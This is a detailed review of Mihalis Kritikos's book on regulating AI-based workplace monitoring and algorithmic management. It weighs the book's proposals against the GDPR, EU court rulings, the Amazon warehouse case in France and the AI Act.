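# Mihalis Kritikos's "Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace" (2023)

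## The book, its origin and the gaps it sets out to fill

Mihalis Kritikos's *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* (2023) is a short monograph on how lawmakers should regulate the AI tools that employers use to watch and manage their staff. It covers two practices that often occur together. Workplace monitoring, which Kritikos also calls surveillance, is the collection of data on workers' activity, location, communications or bodies. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, evaluate or discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of a human manager. Kritikos offers 40 numbered policy proposals, which he calls options, to address both.

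Emerald published the book on 11 December 2023 as volume 10 of *Advances in Research Ethics and Integrity*, a series edited by the research ethics consultant Ron Iphofen. The copyright page gives the year as 2024, so library catalogues list it as Kritikos (2024). It has 118 numbered pages. Fourteen of its options concern law, ten governance and sixteen ethics, and most take up a page or two. Earlier volumes collected chapters by many authors. This one was the first in the series to print a single author's text, followed by comments from four readers and the author's reply.

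Emerald lets anyone read the front matter, the two introductions (one by Iphofen, one by Kritikos), option 1, the contents list and the index, and this account of the book rests on those parts. Most of the other chapters are behind a paywall, even one-page chapters such as Kritikos and Iphofen's *Workplace Monitoring Should Be Considered as High-Risk* (2023). (Emerald's chapter pages credit Iphofen as co-author. The title page names Kritikos alone.)

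Kritikos is a technology lawyer who worked for many years as a legal and ethics adviser at the European Parliament. His unit served the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), which commissions studies on technology for members of the Parliament. He also worked in the European Commission's ethics review service, where he wrote guidance notes on new technologies and helped design the ethics checks for EU research funding. That job probably explains option 25, an ethics appraisal of publicly funded research on workplace monitoring, which few labour lawyers would have thought to propose.

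### Moore's study

The book grew out of a study of digital surveillance at work that STOA commissioned in 2019 from Phoebe Moore, then at the University of Leicester's business school. The study, *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* (Moore, 2020), lists Kritikos as the administrator responsible.

Moore searched academic databases for research on electronic performance monitoring and reviewed the law on privacy and data protection. Legal and health-and-safety experts then answered nine questions about their own countries, including which kinds of tracking are common, what limits the law sets and what role workers' representatives play. She used their answers to write ten case studies, covering seven EU countries, the United Kingdom, Norway and Nigeria. Finally, she and her assistants interviewed ten workers. Two were content moderators and two worked in call centres,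 jobs usually associated with heavy monitoring. The others included a dentist, a creative director and a financial analyst.

The worst accounts came from the moderators, who checked posts for a large social network. They had to get through 4,000 items a day and log out of the system to go to the toilet. The dentist described cameras and logins at seemingly every turn, and a boss who rang the desk each day at closing time to make sure nobody had left early. (The telephone call, at least, required no AI.)

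None of the workers in the ten accounts felt that an employer had meaningfully consulted them about data collection. Most of those who had "consented" did so by logging in to software they needed for their work. An industrial designer did so by signing her contract, because she couldn't get the job otherwise. Moore reports that none of the workers knew of a union they could join. She also cites a survey of 7,500 workers by the British union Prospect, in which 48 per cent did not know what data their employers collected about them.

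Moore's evidence on strain is weaker than her summary of it. She concludes that all the workers felt the psychological strain of surveillance. But the financial analyst described good conditions and did not feel excessively tracked, and a consultant for an international organisation had noticed little monitoring beyond the login system. A call centre team leader felt pressed to work faster, but she also found that tracking motivated her to give better service. Three of the ten workers were describing former jobs, two of which pre-dated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Ten interviews can show that a practice exists and what it is like to live with, but not how common it is, and Moore claims no statistical weight for them in her methods chapter. Kritikos was less careful in *Workplace monitoring in the era of artificial intelligence* (2020), a post on the Parliament's research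 blog, where he lists a "rapid increase of employees' stress and anxiety" among the study's findings.

Moore ends with four recommendations:

- Worker representatives should take part at every stage, from the first decision about whether tracking is necessary to the regular checks afterwards. A union officer trained in data protection should work beside the company's data protection officer, with equal authority.
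- Every EU country should write co-determination into its labour law. This is a legal right of workers' representatives to share in certain company decisions, beyond being informed or consulted. Moore's model is Germany, where works councils negotiate changes on the shop floor and workers' representatives sit on supervisory boards.
- Businesses should draw up certification schemes and codes of conduct, and employer associations should help to write the codes.
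- Governance of data should be collective, because employers can use data about many workers to draw inferences about any one of them. Moore suggests that even consent could become something a union gives on the workers' behalf, an idea she admits is more controversial.

In his introduction to *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace*, Kritikos presents the book as a follow-up that turns these four areas into detailed requirements and adds a legal and governance perspective. The change is somewhat larger than this description suggests. Worker representatives are central to Moore's recommendations, whereas in Kritikos's list they are the subject of option 1, and most of the other options' titles propose new laws, public bodies and ethics procedures. Several of these proposals, such as an ombudsman for employment affairs and protection for whistleblowers, have no counterpart in Moore's four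 areas.

Kritikos seems to have drafted the introduction soon after Moore's study came out. In it he reuses sentences from his December 2020 blog post almost word for word and calls the Commission's legislative proposal on AI "upcoming", although the Commission published it in April 2021. Before the book came out in 2023, Kritikos (2022), in *The consolidation of remote working and the fear of "invisible" surveillance*, also told readers of the Greek newspaper *Kathimerini* about productivity-monitoring software and how European and Greek lawmakers were handling telework.

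### What the GDPR gives a worker

Much of the book presupposes the GDPR, which has governed the use of personal data in the EU, including workers' data, since 2018. An employer needs one of six lawful grounds to collect such data. These include consent, necessity for a contract (for example, collecting bank details to pay wages), a legal obligation, and the employer's "legitimate interests", provided the worker's interests and rights do not outweigh them.

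Consent is close to the weakest protection in employment. Under the GDPR, it counts only if a person gives it freely, specifically and knowingly, through a clear act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not qualify. But a worker who refuses is refusing the person who decides on pay, shifts and dismissal, which is why Moore notes that most people in the field consider meaningful consent from workers nearly impossible to obtain. Employers can also rely on another legal ground, in which case a worker's refusal does not by itself stop them from collecting the data.

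The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before riskier processing of data starts. According to guidance Moore cites, an employer that plans to monitor staff should describe the monitoring, the hardware or software and how long it will keep the data. It should also explain why the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to workers and set out how it will reduce them. The affected employees and the data protection officer should be involved, and if a high risk remains, the assessment has to go to the national data protection authority. The obvious weakness is that the employer assesses its own plan. Moore proposes that unions co-write the assessment and that it be published.

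A separate rule, Article 22, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a dismissal. There are exceptions, for example when a contract makes the automated decision necessary, but the worker can then still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Whether a decision rests "solely" on automated processing can be disputed, for instance when software ranks the staff and a manager approves the bottom five for dismissal after a cursory review.

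Article 88 of the GDPR matters most for a book of proposals because it lets member states make more specific rules on employees' personal data, by law or by collective agreement, covering anything from recruitment to the end of the contract. Those rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency and monitoring systems. Because states don't have to make such rules, a worker's protection varies with the country and with whether there is a union to negotiate an agreement.

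Moore calls the GDPR's transparency rules a "game-changer", though she wants far more. Kritikos was less enthusiastic in 2020, stressing that the regulation gives little guidance on balancing competing interests, which leaves organisations to manage the risks of AI under threat of heavy sanctions without knowing quite what compliance requires. He was speaking up for employers as much as workers, and he returns to this concern in option 1, where he writes that neither should have to cope with the technology alone.

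The regulation may soon change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a package of amendments, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions. According to Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, a study from the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's original proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

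### What Kritikos thinks the law misses

The diagnosis takes up only a few pages, and much of it is assertion. Kritikos first claims that lawmakers designed employment law around traditional management structures, so that control through real-time data and machine learning leads to decisions with an "accountability paradox", a phrase he does not explain in the introduction. He presumably means that lawmakers wrote the rules on discipline and dismissal assuming that a manager has reasons and can state them. If a productivity score triggers the warning, the manager may not know why the score fell, and the firm that wrote the software is not the employer. This argument is plausible, but the reader has to supply it. Neither introduction names a statute that failed or a worker who lost a case for this reason.

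Kritikos does argue for his second claim, that individual data rights are too weak for one worker to use alone. In Option 1, he grants that the rights to see one's data and to contest an automated decision are essential, but says the technology is now so pervasive and complex that a single person can't be expected to understand it, let alone challenge its results. He therefore turns to collective bargaining. Moore's interviews give this some support, since people whose employers never told them why they were collecting data are badly placed to object. But Turki's article features Uber drivers who used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers, so individual rights can evidently help. Kritikos's wording, that these rights are "not sufficient", is safer than calling them "useless".

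The third claim is that employers know far more than workers do. Kritikos's introduction covers this in one sentence, and the option on it, Kritikos and Iphofen's *Acknowledge and Address the High Informational Asymmetries* (2023), is one page long. Yet Moore's interviews support this claim best. A travel agency worker agreed to new tracking software without learning its purpose, and the data later appeared in his appraisals. The international consultant decided during his interview to ask what information his organisation held on him.

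Kritikos is more tentative about harm. He writes that monitoring "may have become" stressful and that it threatens trust between employers and staff, but concedes that it can expose dishonest workers. Iphofen goes further in his introduction, citing an "extensive analysis" of existing law and policy to claim that AI surveillance has revealed significant gaps in law and oversight. The introductions include little of that analysis, and the bibliography is at most two pages long. The diagnosis may still be right, but a reader who doubts it will have to look for the evidence elsewhere, starting with Moore.

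Three years later, two labour law scholars, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), reached much the same view. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, they argue that a system can satisfy every data protection rule and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules and excessive pressure. This point is sharper than any in the two introductions because it traces the gap to the purpose of privacy law, so better enforcement of the GDPR would not close it. The agreement is not entirely independent, though, since Moore had already drawn on De Stefano's work in 2020 to argue that regulation should be collective.

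## The options in the order they would be used

Kritikos sorts his options by type, so ethics by design, which developers would need before they write any code, is number thirty-five, while penalties are number four. Iphofen writes in his introduction to *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* that some options follow on from each other and some need connecting legislation before anyone can use them. The table below lists the options in the order they would be used. Most placements are based on the option's title, and a few options would fit in two places.

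| Step | Who acts | Main options | Related options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether to monitor | Lawmaker | Moratorium on certain tools (26); keylogging, biometrics and employees' own devices (21) | Review of existing law (2); new law on monitoring (3); digital strategies (23); concepts of worker and surveillance (30); misuse (37) |
| 2. Involve workers | Lawmaker, then employer and union | Collective agreements (1) | Code of ethical monitoring (15); training (24); ethical charter (29); information asymmetries (31) |
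| 3. Assess and design | Employer and software developer | DPIA (12); consent (13); ethics by design (35) | Data governance strategy (11); risk assessment methods (20); ethics appraisal of research (25); sandboxing, or supervised trials (34); security by design (36) |
| 4. Run and check | Employer and auditor | Transparency (6); audits (19); human oversight (27) | Right to disconnect (7); health and safety (8); psychosocial risks (14); certification (16); explainable tools (28); ethical leadership (38); "smart" tools for ethical risks (40) |
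| 5. Contest and enforce | Regulator, ombudsman or court | Penalties (4); explanation (5); ombudsman (18); appeal and redress (39) | Whistleblower protection (9); oversight body (17); expert group (22) |

### Step 1: decide whether to monitor at all

In option 26, Kritikos asks lawmakers to consider a temporary ban on certain monitoring tools. The option mentions emotion recognition, which the EU's AI Act has since banned for most workplace uses. Option 21 covers three practices with particular risks: keylogging (software that records what a worker types), workplace biometrics such as fingerprint scanners, and "bring your own device" arrangements, in which staff use their own phones or laptops for work.

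The GDPR forbids employers from processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, but it does not ban keylogging by name. For most other monitoring, the employer has to show that the data are necessary for a stated purpose. The employer makes that judgement first, and a regulator may review it years later, if at all. A moratorium would add to existing law by requiring employers and software companies to persuade the lawmaker before using the tool.

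Moore reaches a similar result without a ban in the four-page options brief that accompanied her study, using a principle she calls "prevention over detection". If a shop can prevent theft without filming its staff all day, it should do so, and rejecting the technology altogether should be a possible outcome of the negotiation.

A moratorium on named tools is easy to get around, because a vendor could drop keylogging and count mouse movements instead. Lawmakers would also have to decide what evidence would end the moratorium. Otherwise, it would either lapse quietly or become permanent.

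### Step 2: involve workers

In option 1, Kritikos wants the law to require employers to consult trade unions or other employee representatives on the methods, objectives and duration of any new form of monitoring before they introduce it. He also wants to revive collective bargaining, widen the legal concept of "employee" and hold employers continuously accountable for their choices about technology and the organisation of work. Representatives would take part "in different degrees of intensity" in decisions based on the data that AI tools collect, but he does not say which degree would apply to which decisions.

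Kritikos titles this option "Putting the Employee in the Driving Seat", but the measures in the readable text would give employees less control than that. An employer with a duty to consult can listen to employees and still install the system. Participation rights could give employees more control, but only if a lawmaker defined them as a share in the decision.

Moore's brief is more demanding. She sets out six steps:

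1. The union and the data protection officer negotiate whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.
2. They select the tools together.
3. They design the roll-out together.
4. They carry out a DPIA.
5. They run the system together.
6. They check and adjust it regularly.

Workers would also be able to control any device that monitors them and to opt out. The DPIA comes too late, at step four, when the parties have already chosen and designed the system and a bad result would mean undoing their own work. The sequence also has no step for handling disputes, but Kritikos addresses these in his options on explanation, appeal and penalties.

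The GDPR gives workers' representatives little say. An employer preparing a DPIA must seek the views of the people affected or their representatives only "where appropriate". National law sometimes goes further. A Spanish law of 2018 already makes employers consult employee representatives about video surveillance and location tracking at work, according to *Employee monitoring* by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The first demand in option 1 would therefore change little for Spanish workers where cameras and GPS are concerned.

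Collective agreements also have a legal limit, which the Court of Justice of the EU set out in *K GmbH* (C-65/23) in December 2024, after Kritikos's paper was published. A German employer had moved staff data to a cloud-based personnel system. A works agreement, the company-level contract between employer and works council, allowed it to transfer certain data, but an employee complained that it had sent more. The Court held that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general rules, including those on necessity and lawful grounds. National courts may fully review whether they do, even where the employer and works council have agreed that the processing is necessary.

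Under the ruling, a weak or badly advised works council cannot sign away its members' data rights, which removes one objection to relying on collective bargaining (option 1). But the ruling also gives employers less reason to negotiate, because even an agreement reached in good faith may not hold up in court. Agreements remain useful for adding protection, such as a ban on using location data in disciplinary cases.

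Lack of expertise is the more common obstacle. *Improving Workplace Data Protection* (Nogarede, Silberman and Bronowicka, 2024) reports on a Brussels workshop of regulators, trade unionists and researchers, where participants said that unions and works councils lack the skills and money to turn data protection principles into concrete agreements. German law lets works councils bring in outside experts at the employer's expense. A similar right would probably help workers more than another duty to consult them.

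### Step 3: assess the system and design it

Option 12 would make a DPIA mandatory for workplace monitoring. Since the GDPR already requires one for high-risk processing, the main gain would be to end arguments about whether a given system is risky enough to need one. Kritikos's title for the option begins with "Ensure Compliance", and compliance seems to be the larger problem. Participants in the workshop that Nogarede and colleagues describe said that companies often carry out no assessment at all and keep poor records of what they process. This is testimony from specialists, not a survey, and Nogarede and colleagues call the evidence of widespread non-compliance anecdotal. If the participants are right, a second law that repeats the duty will not help much unless somebody outside the company reads the assessments.

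In option 13, Kritikos proposes redefining consent. Moore's idea of consent given through a union is one version of this. *K GmbH* makes that difficult under present law because an agreement between an employer and a works council cannot replace the GDPR's conditions. The GDPR also treats consent as an individual's act, so lawmakers would probably have to amend it. They could instead stop relying on consent for monitoring and focus on the rules for necessity, which apply whether or not a worker consents.

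Ethics by design means building ethical requirements into a system during its specification and development, so that nobody has to bolt them on afterwards. Kritikos and Iphofen (2023), in *Ethics by Design*, give it a single page. The European Commission's guidance for EU-funded AI research, *Ethics by Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is much fuller. It starts from six principles:

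- respect for human agency
- privacy and data governance
- fairness
- individual, social and environmental well-being
- transparency
- accountability and oversight

Developers turn each principle into requirements for the system, and each requirement into tasks at particular stages of the project, from setting objectives through collecting data to testing.

Suppose a company is building software that scores warehouse staff. Respect for human agency might become a requirement that workers can correct a misleading score. At the design stage, the team adds a button for workers to report that a conveyor belt had jammed. At the testing stage, someone checks that pressing it changes the score. A team that built the scoring formula first and considered ethics only in the final month would probably find that the database had nowhere to store the worker's explanation.

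Kritikos worked for the Commission's ethics review service and may have contributed to this guidance, but his biography in the book does not name the guidance notes he wrote there.

Article 25 of the GDPR is a narrower rule of the same kind. It requires data protection "by design and by default", and Nogarede and colleagues point to official guidance that organisations may process personal data only with systems that have data protection built in. This duty falls on the employer, who usually buys the software ready-made and cannot rewrite it. But because the software is ready-made, a single change to a widely used product could improve conditions in thousands of workplaces at once. Ethics by design could also cover matters that Article 25 leaves out, such as whether a target is humanly achievable. The weakness of ethics by design is that the developer's customer is the employer, so a project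 team can write "well-being" into its specification and still deliver what the employer ordered.

### Step 4: run the system and check it

Once a system is running, the employer has to tell workers about it (option 6), keep a person involved in its decisions (option 27) and let somebody audit it (option 19). The GDPR already covers much of option 6 by requiring employers to tell workers what data they collect, why and for how long. For decisions made without human involvement, employers must also provide meaningful information about the logic. However, the law cannot easily ensure that workers have the time and confidence to use this information.

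Human oversight is thinner in the GDPR, since an employer can avoid the right to human intervention by having a manager sign each decision. For option 27 to add something, the law would need to say what the person must be able to do: see the underlying data, hear the worker's side and overrule the software without having to justify it to a superior. (The AI Act now has its own oversight duties for certain employment systems.)

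Audits look like the strongest of the three because they do not depend on the employer's account of its own system. The GDPR gives regulators investigative powers but sets no timetable of regular algorithm audits, so option 19 would fill a gap. Nogarede and colleagues describe three ways in which outside experts already audit systems without the company's help:

- Workers request copies of their own data under the GDPR and pool them. Companies may send incomplete or illegible files, or nothing.
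- Workers take regular screenshots of their app, or let a program do so. This usually needs a fairly large group.
- One worker shares a login with an expert, who examines what the app collects and where it sends the data. This can work with a single volunteer.

These methods can expose parts of a system's logic, but seldom all of it. Investigators have used them mainly on delivery and transport platforms, where workers have the app on a phone. A warehouse or office system that runs on the employer's own machines would be harder to inspect from outside, so a legal right of access for auditors would matter most there.

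### Step 5: contest decisions and enforce the rules

In option 5, Kritikos proposes a right to obtain an explanation of a decision and to challenge it. The Court of Justice has since interpreted the GDPR as including much of the right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs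 secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

If an app automatically cut off a courier's account, she could expect to learn which data counted against her and, perhaps, that three fewer late deliveries would have kept her above the threshold. The company could not simply give her its source code instead. But the ruling concerns automated decisions as the GDPR defines them, so option 5 would add most if it also covered decisions that a manager formally makes after reading a score.

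Kritikos also proposes an ombudsman for employment affairs and workplace monitoring (18) and a system of appeal and redress (39). Workers can already complain to a data protection authority, which is cheaper than suing, but they often don't. One participant at the workshop said that employers treat a worker who uses GDPR rights as hostile to the firm. An ombudsman could help if it took up cases without naming the worker.

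Member states could achieve part of this without creating a new institution. Article 80(2) of the GDPR lets them allow non-profit organisations to bring complaints without a mandate from any individual, so a union could act while the worker stayed anonymous. According to Nogarede and colleagues, no member state except possibly Denmark had allowed this by 2024. Such complaints would not win compensation for anyone.

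Penalties (option 4) need new law less than any other part of the system. The GDPR already permits fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. *Décisions automatisées*, from the French data protection authority (CNIL), announces a sanction of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions. Participants in the Brussels workshop complained that authorities fine too rarely, and raising the maximum would not change that. Kritikos wants to attach "strict conditionalities" to his penalties but does not explain the phrase in his introduction. If he means conditions such as barring offenders from public contracts, they could take effect without waiting for a fine.

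### A worked example: Amazon's scanners in France

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they put away, pick or pack. Amazon used the data to manage stock, move staff between tasks and appraise each worker weekly. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports 43 quality indicators. Supervisors could see the time of each scan, the worker's latest error and any interruptions.

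On 27 December 2023 CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) identifies three indicators that the authority considered unlawful:

| Indicator | When it registered |
|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | The worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| "Idle time" | The scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | The scanner was inactive for between one and ten minutes |

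CNIL accepted that Amazon needed precise monitoring to run its warehouses. It objected that the two inactivity indicators could force workers to justify every pause, that the "stow machine gun" indicator tracked their storage work to the nearest second, and that Amazon already had plenty of other real-time data. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data and indicators for every worker for 31 days, when live data plus, for example, weekly totals would have been enough. CNIL found other breaches too. Until April 2020, Amazon had not properly informed temporary workers about the data collection. It also told staff and visitors too little about its cameras, and several people shared one account, with a weak password, for the video software.

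Amazon appealed in March 2024, as Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024) reported. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held all three indicators lawful. According to *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, the court found that the indicators did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on privacy or on healthy and safe working conditions. The court still held the 31-day storage unlawful, but cut the fine to €15 million.

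PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons for each indicator. The 1.25-second flag served to catch storage errors and did not set a working speed. The idle flag appeared only after ten continuous minutes and did not govern legal breaks. The latency indicator covered the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. This description is narrower than CNIL's, which may explain part of the disagreement.

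A worker might shelve two items one second apart and later stop for twelve minutes. Amazon may flag both events and send a supervisor over. If the worker has one such stop per shift for twenty shifts, Amazon's old system would hold twenty separate entries after four weeks, while weekly totals would leave only four numbers. The final ruling protects the worker from the indiscriminate month-long file, but not from the flag or the supervisor's visit.

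Only a new substantive limit would clearly have changed that result. If France had legislated on monitoring (option 3) or suspended inactivity timers (option 26), the court could not have approved the idle flag as a legitimate interest. Option 21, on keylogging, biometrics and personal devices, would probably not have covered a company scanner. Stronger rules on psychosocial risk (option 14) might have added weight to CNIL's argument about continuous pressure, depending on their wording.

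An audit (option 19) or an independently checked DPIA (option 12) could have caught the storage problem early, since a reviewer would obviously ask why anyone needs each indicator for 31 days, and Amazon could not answer that in court. Catching it early would have helped, because the case ended six years after CNIL inspected the warehouses in November 2019.

Several options would have added nothing. French labour law already requires employers to consult the works council before they introduce staff monitoring, so the consultation duty in option 1 was already in force. The GDPR already required Amazon to inform its temporary workers, and the company did not contest that breach, so a further right to transparency (option 6) would only have added another breach. An explanation (option 5) would only have restated the ten-minute threshold to workers. The fine was far below the legal maximum for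 a company of Amazon's size, so CNIL already had the power to impose a heavier penalty (option 4).

The case does support Kritikos on one point, his 2020 complaint that the GDPR offers little guidance on balancing competing interests. A specialist regulator and a supreme court applied the same balancing test to the same three indicators and reached opposite conclusions. The Council of State nevertheless saw no reasonable doubt about the law and refused to refer the question to the Court of Justice, so employers in other EU countries still have no binding answer on whether they may time a worker's pauses.

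## Workplace monitoring as high-risk AI, and EU law since the book

Three of Kritikos's options deal directly with AI legislation. Option 32 would treat workplace monitoring as high-risk, option 33 would define AI and algorithmic management broadly, and option 10 would put review clauses into labour law and future AI laws. Kritikos and Iphofen give a single page each to option 32 and option 33, *Adopt a Broad Definition of AI and Algorithmic Management* (2023).

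Option 10 is the most technical. EU lawmakers often leave details to the Commission, which can amend parts of a law through "delegated acts" or set uniform rules for applying it through "implementing acts". A review clause requires regular checks on whether the law still works. Kritikos had worked on such acts at the European Institute of Public Administration. The approach suits monitoring because a list of risky tools can go out of date within a few years.

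The title of option 10 refers to "any upcoming AI legislative proposals", so Kritikos probably wrote it, like the introduction to *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace*, before the Commission published its AI proposal in April 2021. Option 32 was largely settled by the time the book came out, because EU negotiators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act two days earlier. The idea was not new even in early 2021, since the Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI had already suggested high-risk status for AI that affects workers' rights.

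### How the AI Act classifies a monitoring tool

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market. It puts fewer on the deployer, who uses the system (here, the employer). Four questions decide whether a monitoring tool is high-risk:

1. **Is it AI?** Under Article 3, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only carries out rules written by people does not count.
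2. **Does Article 5 prohibit it?** The prohibitions include most systems that infer workers' emotions.
3. **Does Annex III list its purpose?** The employment entry covers AI for recruitment and for decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal. It also covers AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance and behaviour.
4. **Does Article 6(3) exempt it?** A listed system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares the ground for a human assessment. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and the GDPR's definition names performance at work as an example.

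Because of the profiling rule, few tools that monitor individuals can qualify for the exemption. Software that converts timesheets into a standard format could still qualify. The provider, which benefits from an exemption, is the first to judge whether its system qualifies and must document that judgement before selling the system.

One hypothetical product uses a model trained on past calls to score call centre agents from 0 to 100, and a manager consults the scores when setting bonuses. Another is a badge reader that checks a card number against a list, opens the door and records the time.

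| Question | Performance scorer | Door log |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI? | Yes: the model infers from past calls how to rate new ones | No: it follows fixed rules, so the classification stops here |
| Prohibited? | Not unless it infers emotions, such as anger in an agent's voice | – |
| In Annex III? | Yes: it monitors and evaluates performance | – |
| Exempt? | No: the provider could call the score "preparatory", but scoring individuals is profiling | – |
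| Result | High-risk | Outside the AI Act, though the GDPR applies |

A door reader that compares a worker's face with the photograph on the badge is probably AI, but it is not necessarily high-risk, because it controls access and does not evaluate anyone. Annex III's separate entry on biometrics also excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

The trouble starts when somebody reuses the log. Suppose a manager pastes six months of entry times into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank the staff by reliability. The chatbot is now evaluating workers' behaviour. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes an AI system in this way can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's much heavier duties. (Few managers who try this are likely to know it.)

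Option 33 matters because the answer to the first question can put a tool outside the AI Act altogether. Amazon's flag for ten idle minutes, over which CNIL and the Council of State disagreed, looks like a fixed threshold, and taken alone it would probably not be covered. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI more broadly, to include statistical and logic-based software, but lawmakers narrowed the definition during the negotiations. Aloisi and De Stefano also point to management tools that the Act misses because they are not AI. For labour law this is an odd place to draw the line, since losing a bonus harms a worker just as much whether the employer used a spreadsheet formula or a neural network.

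### What high-risk status requires

Article 26 requires an employer using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system, and must generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, summarises the employer's duties as informing workers and ensuring oversight. This omits the logs and some smaller duties, but fairly reflects how little the Act requires of employers. Article 26 does not require them to negotiate with workers or hear their views.

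Providers have more to do, including managing risks, checking training data and writing technical documentation, but for employment systems they certify their own compliance without an outside auditor. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the Parliament, that the Act largely exempts private employers from its fundamental rights impact assessment.

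The right to an explanation in Article 86 is broader than the GDPR's in that it covers significant decisions an employer bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a manager makes the final choice. A call centre agent who lost a large bonus could therefore ask what part the score played and what the main elements of the decision were. But Article 86 gives her no right to have the decision reviewed or reversed, so it provides only part of option 5, which calls for both an explanation and a means of challenge.

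The labour lawyers De Stefano and Wouters (2022) warned in *AI and digital tools in workplace management and evaluation*, a study for STOA, that the draft Act could work as a "ceiling". Any system that met its standards would then enter workplaces almost freely, and stronger labour protections would lose their force. Article 2(11) of the final Act addresses much of this concern by letting the EU and member states keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, and encourage or allow collective agreements that are more favourable. It does not require them to do so, and workers in a country that adds nothing have only the Act's basic duties to rely on.

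### The ban on emotion recognition

For emotion recognition, the AI Act goes further than the moratorium in option 26. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work. Unlike a moratorium, the ban stays in force without renewal until lawmakers repeal it. A breach can cost a company €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

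The ban has an exception for "medical or safety reasons". The Progressive Post's *Reclaiming workers' rights in the age of AI* calls it a major loophole for "health and safety", but the Act's wording is somewhat narrower. A haulage company might defend a system that detects panic in drivers. An employer measuring stress across an office would have a harder case, even if it called the project a wellbeing programme.

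The Act also defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, so the ban probably doesn't cover software that detects irritation in the wording of a worker's emails, although the employer learns much the same thing. The ban also doesn't apply to keyloggers or inactivity timers, which a moratorium could have covered.

### A delayed start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for systems listed in Annex III, which include those used in employment, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Data Protection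 Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to publish the technical standards that will show providers how to comply.

It is less clear when Article 86's right to an explanation takes effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III. Those sections contain the classification rules and most duties of providers and employers, but Article 86 is in chapter IX, so workers may formally have had the right since August 2026. Until the classification rules apply, however, they would struggle to prove that a system is high-risk.

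Article 111 could weaken the duties for much longer. As adopted in 2024, it exempted most high-risk systems already in use by the start date unless their design later changed significantly. If that cut-off has moved with the start date, as seems likely, an employer could install scoring software in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet any of the high-risk duties.

The Act also required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* describes a draft that coincided with the final text of the Omnibus. Such guidelines don't bind courts, but vendors will probably follow them when labelling borderline tools.

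The Act as adopted contains a close counterpart to Option 10. The Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act, and it must consider once a year whether the high-risk list and the prohibitions need changing. However, regular review does not necessarily lead to more protection. Lewis Silkin describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to the Act, and its most consequential change was the delay.

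### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps, is much closer to what Kritikos proposed. It presumes that these workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise, as the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* notes. Platforms must explain their automated systems, and only a human may suspend or close an account. Workers can demand an explanation and a review of such a decision. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations.

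The directive also lets workers' representatives call in an expert, and the platform must pay for this if it has more than 250 workers in the country. This would help with the lack of expertise that weakens option 1.

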